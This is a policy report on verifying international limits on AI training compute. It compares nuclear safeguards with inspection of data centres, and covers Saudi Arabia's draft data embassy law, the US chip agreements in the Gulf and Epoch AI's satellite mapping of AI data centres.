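Inspectors get their powers from a safeguards agreement with a country's government, and have no general right to enter the country. The agreement may cover particular items, like Algeria's in 1992, or it may be comprehensive, like Syria's, and cover all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. Under a comprehensive agreement, the government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits.

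*Design information.* A government must also describe its nuclear facilities. The old rule required this only about six months before nuclear material arrived, which would have allowed a country to build most of a reactor in secret. In 1992 the IAEA began asking governments to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. The early deadline mattered in Syria because, according to the original allegation, the reactor contained no nuclear material when Israel bombed it, so inspectors who could only count uranium would have found none.

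Routine inspections mostly take place at sites the government has declared. If the government's information and explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection, with access to other places. The government still has to agree, although the Board can declare the matter urgent and treat a refusal as a breach. The IAEA requested special inspections of two sites in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA never formally requested a special inspection in Syria, though it asked repeatedly for ordinary visits.

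Syria argued that it had no further obligations to the inspectors because the locations were military. The IAEA replied that a comprehensive safeguards agreement has no exception for military sites, and offered to arrange visits in ways that would protect Syria's secrets. The IAEA was probably right about the law, but Syria still controlled access to the sites.

Iraq and North Korea showed how easily a country could run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, this led to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that greatly widens inspections. A government that accepts it reports more of its nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for undeclared work.

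The protocol is voluntary. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Syria had not signed one by September 2026. In Iran, inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The IAEA measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before the attacks but does not know how much is left.

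### Inspections as a condition of supply

Suppliers can apply pressure before a facility exists. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, several exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions for nuclear sales. At first, a buyer had to accept safeguards mainly on what it bought. In 1992 the group adopted a stricter rule, known as full-scope safeguards. A country that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state can buy reactors, fuel and other specialised equipment only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material from elsewhere.

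Algeria could accept inspections at its Argentine-built reactor under the old approach and still build another in secret. Under the new rule, a secret reactor would put supply for the declared one at risk. Argentina and China later joined the group, China in 2004.

The rule has gaps. Each government enforces it through its own export controls, not under a treaty. China has continued to supply reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards, and China says an older agreement covers them. The group made an exception for India in 2008. North Korea has never been a member, and Syria already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the rule could do little to stop a secret sale between the two.

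### Comparing AI chips with nuclear material

The countries that supply AI chips and chip-making machines could similarly refuse to sell to a host unless it declared all its large data centres and let inspectors visit them. This condition might work better for AI chips than for reactors, because so few companies can make the chips. North Korea's reactor follows a British design from the 1950s and runs on natural uranium, so it does not need an enrichment plant. No similarly isolated country can make leading AI chips in large numbers.

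The condition would have to cover the whole country. If it covered only the chips in one shipment, the host could put other chips in the same building and keep inspectors away from them, much as Algeria's 1992 agreement left gaps around the reactor. The condition would also have to start before the host had stockpiled chips, since a host with 10,000 H100s could refuse to declare them and go without the next delivery.

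Uranium also leaves better evidence than chips do. Inspectors found uranium particles at Dair Alzour nine months after Syria began clearing the site, and at a related location 17 years after the bombing. Chips leave no such contamination, so if a host removed them before an inspection, samples from the floor would not show that they had been there. A host could move 10,000 H100s in ten or so lorries, since a server with eight of them weighs about 130 kilograms and the full load would weigh roughly 160 tonnes.

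But much of the IAEA's case against Syria came from evidence other than radioactivity: the size of the building, the power supply, the pumps, the purchase records and the changes Syria made after the attack. A data centre would leave similar evidence. The hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s would give off about 16 megawatts of heat, compared with 25 for the Syrian reactor, and its cooling system would be harder to remove than its servers. However, as Algeria's towers show, an oversized cooling system may have no hidden purpose. Finding one at the national cloud would justify an inspection but would not prove that anyone was training AI.

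Ordinary uses complicate AI inspections more than nuclear ones. Few buyers have an innocent reason to hide tonnes of uranium fuel, whereas millions of AI chips do legal work every day. Even a declared research reactor can have more than one purpose, as the dispute over Algeria shows, but nuclear inspectors can look for a short list of signs, such as missing fuel or separated plutonium. An AI inspector would often have to distinguish permitted from forbidden calculations on the same machine.

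The amount that matters is also less stable for chips than for uranium. By an IAEA yardstick, the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60 per cent would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, or about 44 kilograms each. That figure stays fairly constant because it depends on physics, but a limit on the number of chips soon becomes too loose as algorithms improve. At Parshall's current rate of algorithmic progress, about 3,300 chips could do next year what takes 10,000 today.

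Remote access is the biggest weakness in the comparison between reactors and data centres. Grossi said the aim in Syria was to know where the uranium was "until the last gram", and cameras now help inspectors do that. Cameras in the national cloud's data centres would not reveal a remote user. Plutonium has to leave a reactor in used fuel, which somebody must process and carry away, whereas a finished AI model can be sent over a network. Inspectors would therefore need an inventory and either the operator's records or some way to check the work on the chips themselves.

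The foreign partner's interest also differs. China and North Korea supplied the reactors, and Algeria and Syria would have kept whatever the reactors produced. The country hosting the national cloud might never receive the model, so it has less reason to defy inspectors for 16 years than Assad's government had.

It might not have to hold out for long. The IAEA took three years from the first allegation to reach its 2011 finding, and another 15 to find the fuel, which was still behind its walls. By the time an investigation that slow reached the national cloud, the three-day run to 10²⁴ FLOP would be over, and the developer could have copied the model abroad and erased it from the machines.

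## Saudi Arabia's data embassy law and the limits of inspection

Syria kept the IAEA's inspectors away from three suspected sites for years, largely by not agreeing to their requests. A country that hosted an undeclared data centre could keep inspectors out in the same way, because foreign officials generally need a government's permission to work on its territory. Some governments now offer foreign customers data centres that even local police could not normally enter. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would allow such data centres.

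### Permission to enter

Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its territory. Richardson and colleagues explain that governments often rely on this principle to claim authority over a data centre. It also keeps other governments' officials out. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A government can pass laws about what its citizens do abroad, but it can't send its police there to enforce them.

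A host can give permission for a single visit, or in advance by signing a treaty, as countries do with nuclear safeguards. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the host in the hypothetical case has no obligations to the agreement's members under it. The main exception to the need for permission is the UN Security Council, which can order a country to accept inspectors, though any of its five permanent members can veto such an order. The Council ordered Iraq to accept inspectors in 1991, after the Gulf War, but Iraq obstructed them for years.

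Officials who enforce export controls have the same problem. The US Bureau of Industry and Security sends officers abroad to check that buyers are using controlled goods as they promised. Even if a buyer agreed to the visit as a condition of the sale, the officers need the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry arranges these visits, and for a time it allowed very few. In October 2022 the Bureau announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, the Bureau would start putting the company on a list that makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, the company could go on the main trade blacklist. China began to cooperate, and that December the Bureau took about two dozen Chinese companies off the first list after completing its checks. The policy gave American officers no new right to enter China, but it meant that refusing a check could restrict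 Chinese companies' access to American goods.

### What a data embassy is

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that is under another country's jurisdiction to an agreed extent. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) traces the idea to Estonia, where cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. In 2017 Estonia made an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important records in Luxembourg, and Monaco made a similar arrangement in 2021. Both were small states that wanted to keep their governments running if the computers at home stopped working.

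Other countries saw hosting as a business opportunity. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, and the United Arab Emirates has made agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Nighat calls such hosts "sovereignty-sellers".

A data embassy may not have the legal protection its name suggests. The business news service EnterpriseAM points out that the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, might not apply to data centres. A foreign government that wants its servers to be off limits therefore needs a specific agreement with the host.

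### The Saudi draft

Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced at Davos in January 2025 that the country was preparing rules for data embassies (Reed Smith, *A new framework for data embassies*). On 14 April the telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published a draft Global AI Hub Law and asked for comments within a month. It said it wanted to attract investment in data centres and AI (CST 2025).

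CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* makes clear that the draft law, despite its name, contains no rules for AI models. Saudi officials would need authority under another law to limit the size of a training run.

Each data embassy, which the draft law calls a hub, can be a whole data centre or a physically separate, clearly marked section of one, so several legal systems could apply in the same building. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three models.

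A foreign government, called the guest country, runs a private hub for its own use and under its own laws, after signing a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The draft law offers "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Saudi authorities could enter only for critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025). Singh's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) also lists cybersecurity threats, which could justify entry much more often than fires.

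*Extended hubs.* An approved company, called the operator, runs the hub under the guest country's laws. This too requires a bilateral agreement, and the guest country must guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws. Lawyers disagree about whom an extended hub would serve. O'Connell describes it as hosting data for the guest country, while Clyde & Co think the operator could use it for itself or its subscribers. The regulator's announcement supports Clyde & Co's reading, because it presents extended hubs as a service for large AI and cloud companies. If that reading is right, an American AI developer could train its own models in Saudi Arabia under American law.

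It is also unclear how well protected an extended hub would be. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reports that the rules for private hubs, which would include the limits on entry, also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. But CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on immunities less clear for extended hubs than for private ones, and Singh expects only limited protection.

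In a *virtual hub*, a company incorporated in Saudi Arabia hosts foreign customers, and the law of each customer's home country governs that customer's data and software. Saudi Arabia has to approve the foreign country but doesn't need a bilateral agreement with it. The foreign country's courts and authorities would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content, and could order the company to preserve it or hand it over. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, but could still "take action" if they reasonably thought that hosting the content might harm Saudi Arabia or another state.

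The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security. According to Pinsent Masons, the law's protections would then continue for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data, although Al Tamimi & Company say the bilateral agreement would set the period for private and extended hubs. Customers could also use this time to train models. In 120 days, the hypothetical site's 10,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 41 training runs at the strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

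CMS reports that Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law, and Nighat still called it a draft in late August 2026.

### Who could let an inspector in

The table shows how the draft might apply if an international inspector wanted to visit each kind of hub. The draft does not cover AI inspections, so the answers are inferences from the rules on entry and jurisdiction.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
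|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | The guest country | An approved operator | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose law covers the data | The guest country's | The guest country's | The customer's home country's |
| When Saudi officials could enter | In emergencies | Probably in emergencies, unless the parties agree otherwise | Under ordinary Saudi law |
| Who could admit an inspector to the building | The guest country | The guest country, through the operator | Saudi Arabia |
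| Who could refuse | The guest country or Saudi Arabia | The guest country or Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| Who could refuse access to code and data | The guest country | The guest country | The customer's home country |

Saudi Arabia appears in every column because it controls the border. An inspector whom the guest country had invited would still need a visa.

A private hub could leave Saudi Arabia with conflicting obligations if it joined an AI agreement and the guest country did not. Saudi Arabia would have promised inspectors access to its territory after promising the guest country that nobody would enter the building. It could end the hosting agreement, but the guest might have months to leave. A host that expects to join an AI agreement would do better to include an exception for inspections in every hosting agreement it signs.

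A data embassy could make inspection easier if the guest country has joined the agreement and the host country has not. Members cannot inspect an ordinary data centre in a country outside the agreement, but a private hub there would be under the guest country's law. The agreement could cover the hub by applying to everything under its members' jurisdiction as well as everything on their territory. A developer trying to escape its own government's rules would then gain nothing from a data embassy. A private hub would be far more useful to a government that had joined the agreement and meant to cheat, because only that government's staff could enter and it could claim that the racks held backup copies of tax records.

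Saudi Arabia could let inspectors count the chips in a virtual hub and read its electricity meter. The draft law defines customer content as software, data, text, images and other material that customers store, send or process. Bills and records of chip use don't obviously fit that definition, so Saudi officials could perhaps demand them from the hosting company. But inspectors would need permission from a customer's home country to examine that customer's code, so a full inspection of a hub with customers from ten countries could require permission from ten governments.

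Saudi Arabia's power to act against content that harms "any other state" might provide a way around this. Somebody would have to persuade the Saudi authorities that training a large model counted as harm, and the authorities might not want to upset a paying customer.

O'Connell notes that a Saudi authority would keep a register of all hubs, the foreign states involved and their agreements. If inspectors could see the register, they would at least have a list of buildings and know which government to ask about each one. The register would be much more useful if it also gave each hub's power supply and number of chips.

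Network traffic might be harder to check. Amrik Sangha, a consultant in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that Saudi Arabia still had to address private fibre-optic cables that could carry data abroad "without monitoring". A remote developer using such a cable might leave no trace with ordinary telecoms companies.

### The American agreements in the Gulf

The United States also has an interest in the Saudi law. EnterpriseAM summarises a Bloomberg report that data embassies could let the US government control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep it away from China. If the United States were the guest country, American law would apply inside the hub, and American officials might be able to enter a building closed to Saudi police. So far, the US government has relied instead on export licences and the companies involved.

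In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centres. The Emirati company G42 is to build a 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with over 300 times the power of the hypothetical site. The US Commerce Department said at the time that American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first 1,000 megawatts, known as Stargate UAE.

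The Saudi plan gives the local company a larger role. HUMAIN, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, agreed to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips as the first part of an order for several hundred thousand over five years. The full order would use 500 megawatts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, plans to provide up to 50 megawatts with HUMAIN by 2028 and to open its own group of data centres in the country in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

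| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Local company | G42 | HUMAIN |
| Planned size | 5,000 MW campus | 500 MW for the Nvidia order |
| Operator | American companies | HUMAIN, with AWS for some capacity |
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Known security terms | Promise to prevent diversion of American technology | Promise to avoid Chinese AI chips |

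In May, the US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to most countries, but exporters still needed licences for the Gulf. Computer Weekly overstated the change when it described it as the end of export controls on these chips.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department licensed sales to G42 and HUMAIN on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its announcement did not spell out these requirements, so the public does not know whether the companies have to name their customers or accept visits. The condition about Chinese chips is a little more specific, but EnterpriseAM describes its enforcement as uncertain.

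How often the companies report could matter a great deal. If each approved chip matches a B200, 35,000 of them would have the computing power of about 79,000 H100s. They could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours, or around 80 such runs between monthly reports.

The Emirati arrangement looks easier for the United States to supervise, because an American operator would hold the records. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, would hold the records at any site it ran itself, and American officials would have to rely on the licence conditions. But in August 2026 Brookings was still describing what the agreements could do "if realized", so this is mostly a comparison of plans.

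### The operator's home country

Under the nationality principle, a government has authority over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues call data centre operators "jurisdictional hooks" because they give their home government a legal basis for exercising authority over a data centre in another country. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to provide data, including data they store abroad. An American court could therefore order Amazon's head office to produce a customer's records from Riyadh without sending anyone to Saudi Arabia.

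The host could forbid the company to comply. The company would then have to break one country's law or the other's, and would probably obey the government that could hurt it more. That is almost certainly the United States for Amazon, but it might be the host country for a small company that does most of its business there.

The hold could be extensive. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the 775 projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues studied, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the shares were 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. The 775 projects represent $360 billion of existing and planned investment, of which the American-operated part is worth about $173 billion. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects and 5 per cent by value.

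American companies account for between 48 and 84 per cent of the value, depending on how much of the 36 per cent without a known operator they run. They account for three-quarters of the value with a known operator.

Investment is a rough measure of computing capacity, because land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. The researchers began their search by asking an AI search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects", which might have turned up more government-backed projects than commercial ones. They think they have underestimated the Chinese share because public information is scarce. Their data also predate the Gulf agreements.

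The word "operator" can also be ambiguous. The study counts a company as an operator if it runs a data centre or provides cloud services there, and lists Senegal among the countries where Chinese operators are concentrated. Yet Senegal's state IT agency was supposed to manage the data centre at Diamniadio, with Huawei providing support. The study may be referring to other projects. But if a support contract can count as operation, a legal claim based on the operator's nationality would be weaker than the figures suggest.

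The national cloud's operator and developer have the same home country. If a private company had built the site to get around the rules at home, its government could question the managers, demand the records and threaten fines. This may be the best way to investigate the site, because it needs no help from the host. If the government was behind the project, it would not want to use these powers.

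### Why a host might refuse

Many governments want to weaken this kind of foreign hold. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that now insist on full operational control of cloud services, and in some cases on majority local ownership. A host can have good reasons for these demands even if it is hiding nothing.

Inspectors could be spies, and there is a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi military. An inspector with access to a data centre's machines might see hospital files or trade secrets, or copy an AI model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Even a floor plan could help an attacker. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East. Brookings points out that an attacker can shut down a large site by hitting its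 cooling systems, transformers or generators, which an inspector would want to record.

Inspectors could reduce this risk by counting servers and reading electricity meters without logging in to anything, and by using their own equipment only after the host had examined it. But inspectors who see less can also learn less about a hidden user. A host with a secret training site would make the same objections as an honest one, so an objection on its own is poor evidence of guilt.

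A host might also complain that inspections are unequal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and does not make them open all their nuclear material to inspectors. An AI regime could be just as unequal if only countries that import chips had to accept inspectors. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity, so the largest data centres could go uninspected while a 16-megawatt national cloud received regular visits. An agreement with the same rules for every member would answer this complaint, but a condition that the United States imposed on its customers would not.

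The fear of being cut off is also reasonable. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had put Nayara under sanctions, and Microsoft chose to apply them although it is an American company. It restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A host that lets inspectors report on its data centres gives suppliers another possible reason to suspend services.

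Nighat is sceptical that data embassies offer much protection against this. Estonia's data embassy relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC and other foreign companies, and Saudi Arabia plans to use American chips, cloud services and software. On this view, the host has already let foreigners into the most sensitive parts of the system, so it has less to lose from an inspector than it thinks. The argument has some merit, but a supplier that wants to keep its customers has a reason to be discreet, whereas an inspector would report to rival governments.

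### Inspection as a condition of sale

A sovereign government can agree to inspections, and governments have done so before to get computers. During the Cold War, the United States controlled the sale of supercomputers, which could forecast the weather but also help design nuclear weapons or break codes. India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray Research to predict the monsoon. The US government blocked the sale of the model India first asked for, but in the late 1980s it allowed the sale of a less powerful one, the X-MP/14, with restrictions on who could use it and for what. India accepted the restrictions, and the machine went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi.

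US export rules in the 1990s listed safeguards that officials could require for sales of powerful computers, including guards, usage logs, limits on remote access and visits to check what the computers were doing. An AI inspector would need very similar safeguards at the national cloud. A reliable log of remote connections, for instance, might reveal that the developer's researchers were using it.

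The seller could also refuse to sell, and its conditions are credible only if the buyer believes it would. In 1977 the Carter administration blocked the sale of a Control Data Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service because it feared military use.

A Cray supercomputer was easier to supervise than an AI data centre. It was a single large machine with a few known users, and the manufacturer's engineers had to maintain it. The owner of 10,000 H100 chips can divide them among many tenants or move them to another building, so inspectors would have to return repeatedly.

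Conditions can also encourage a buyer to do without the seller. India set up its own supercomputer centre in 1988 and in 1991 introduced its first machine, the PARAM 8000, which it built from processors it could buy abroad. A country that wanted to avoid American conditions on AI chips would find this much harder, at least until China had enough advanced chips to export.

To have a Saudi hub inspected, the supplier would need signed commitments from three parties. Saudi Arabia would have to let inspectors into the country, the guest country would have to waive its immunity for the visit, and the operator would have to promise access to its records.

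### Claims from investors

A host country that let inspectors in might have to close a data centre because of what they found. Many countries have signed investment treaties, which promise foreign investors fair treatment, and compensation if the state takes their property. An investor can usually bring a claim before an international tribunal without going through the host's courts.

These claims can be expensive. After Germany decided in 2011 to speed up its withdrawal from nuclear power, the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2021, Germany settled the dispute by agreeing to pay Vattenfall about €1.4 billion, as part of a larger deal with four power companies. A poorer country hosting a billion-dollar data centre might decide that joining an AI agreement was not worth the risk of such a claim.

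The risk is smaller if the host can show that it acted for a genuine public purpose and treated investors alike. Philip Morris, for example, lost its claim against Uruguay's tobacco packaging rules in 2016. A host could also add a clause to each new contract letting it close the site without compensation for breaking an AI agreement. Existing sites are harder to deal with, particularly commercial data centres like those in Malaysia, where foreign investors own the buildings and have borrowed billions against future rent.

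The national cloud belongs to the host, so closing it would not take a building away from the developer. The developer might still have a claim over its operating contract or its unpaid loan, depending on the treaty, but it would have a weak case if it had lied about the site. In 2006 a tribunal refused to hear a claim by the Spanish company Inceysa over a contract for vehicle inspection stations in El Salvador, because Inceysa had won the contract with false information in its bid.

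## Epoch AI's satellite map and the search for undeclared data centres

Inspectors can ask to visit a data centre only if they know or suspect that it exists. Intelligence agencies search in secret, so the best public guide to what a search can find is a map by Epoch AI, the research group that also traces AI chips to their owners. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had mapped 96 AI data centres, with a combined 15,100 megawatts of power for their computing hardware.

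According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leads on these sites come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For instance, after The New York Times alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of one county, found buildings on a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

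### From cooling fans to chips

From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. To count the fans, they buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

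Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they need. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates what each unit can cool from its type, its size and its fans. The researchers then calculate:

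power for computing hardware = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

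Permits can also help estimate a data centre's power demand. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. The generators' combined power is often close to the site's full demand, though some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup.

To estimate how many chips a site holds, the researchers divide its hardware power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. This requires knowing which type of chip is inside. If nobody has published that, they assume the site contains whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

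Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site with 100 megawatts of hardware would usually get an estimate between 71 and 140 megawatts. Its chip counts are less certain because it often has to guess the chip model. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 megawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

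Epoch AI reduces these errors by comparing sources. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, it had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so other groups may find the work hard to repeat.

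### What the map leaves out

In November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for chips in known facilities was also 15 per cent, but the map's coverage has since grown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent for September 2026, and the estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent, with a wide 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

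The other 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI studies the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing from its data, and Epoch AI says that together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

The method also works abroad. The map includes DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, which at 473 megawatts is the fifth-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI has also studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and put its computing capacity at 7 per cent of the largest American site's.

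Users are much harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Researchers who are unsure which part of Google uses Google's own building are unlikely to be able to tell from a photograph which of DayOne's tenants is using Nusajaya.

Small sites are hard to identify in satellite images because they can use ordinary-looking buildings and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would normally need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping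 container.

The 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection rests on one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The test also used data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Even when satellite images reveal a data centre, they are unlikely to show whether it is for AI, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

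Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a comparatively unlikely place to hide AI compute.

### Evidence from records and people

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether the suspected country has to agree to them. The table shows whether each of the main methods needs that agreement and which of the four possible secrets it could reveal. The entries on secrets are inferences from what each method measures.

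| Method | Existence | Size | User | Purpose | Does the host have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Electricity data | Large sites | Roughly | No | Rarely | Usually |
| Customs data | Sometimes | Number of chips | Only the buyer | No | No, if exporting countries share records |
| Financial intelligence | Sometimes | Roughly | Sometimes | Rarely | No, if the banks are abroad |
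| Supplier records | Sometimes | Often | Only the buyer | No | No, if the suppliers are abroad |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it helps |
| Interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for people in the host country |
| Site visits | Hidden parts of a known site | Yes | With the operator's records | With activity logs or code | Yes |

An AI data centre draws a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Electricity data can therefore produce a list of candidate sites, but other evidence has to narrow it down. Wasil and colleagues count power monitoring among the methods that need no consent, because spies might obtain the grid's data. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the electricity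 company has to cooperate, which is more realistic when no espionage is involved.

Investigators can also use customs and supplier records. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for countries that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need. Data centres contain many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using suppliers' documents to find hidden sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on tracking chips rather than on finding secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several buildings, each of which might be too small to notice.

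These records would be good evidence of the national cloud's size. An order for 10,000 H100s is hard to explain as hardware for tax records and hospital files, even if the buyer's name is correct.

Financial records could help reveal undeclared data centres. American banks have to report suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. If a hidden user pays rent, the payments may identify it, but the national cloud's developer has a loan contract that explains its payments. An auditor might learn more from the site's income, because a government that owns $300 million worth of AI chips and earns nothing from them should be able to explain what they are for.

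Whistleblowers can reveal all four secrets, even if the host keeps inspectors out. Financial rewards may encourage them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. After Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, three whistleblowers shared $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. An AI agreement would need another source of money for rewards, because its members could not fine a host that had never joined.

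The number of insiders also matters. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers on three large AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret project would try to use fewer people, and could do so as AI systems take over more of the programming and research.

Investigators can interview engineers separately and compare their answers, without waiting for one to come forward. The government where the engineers live has to allow this, and it is unlikely to if it is behind the project.

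Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors visiting a site check each chip's identifier against a declared list, look for signs of tampering, and read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. Inspectors can learn the site's size by counting chips, and they could learn from the logs how the chips have been used, but only if the operator cannot alter the logs.

Visits to declared sites do little to find undeclared ones. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reports that the older nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although every secret programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system introduced with the Additional Protocol, but an undiscovered failure would not be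 in the record. The inspectors also depended heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, as they did in Syria.

### Sites that mix AI and ordinary computing

Inspectors with access to a site can compare its electricity use with what the declared chips should need. If the site uses much more, it may contain undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this power accounting and says it is difficult when a site mixes AI chips with other chips, or old chips with new ones.

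Suppose a 16-megawatt site reports that half its electricity, including cooling, goes to ordinary government servers. The servers' power use depends on their age and how busy they are, so inspectors can't predict it exactly. If the servers need 20 per cent less than reported, the missing 1.6 megawatts could run about 1,000 undeclared H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The same discrepancy would be easier to spot at a site running one known type of AI chip at a steady rate.

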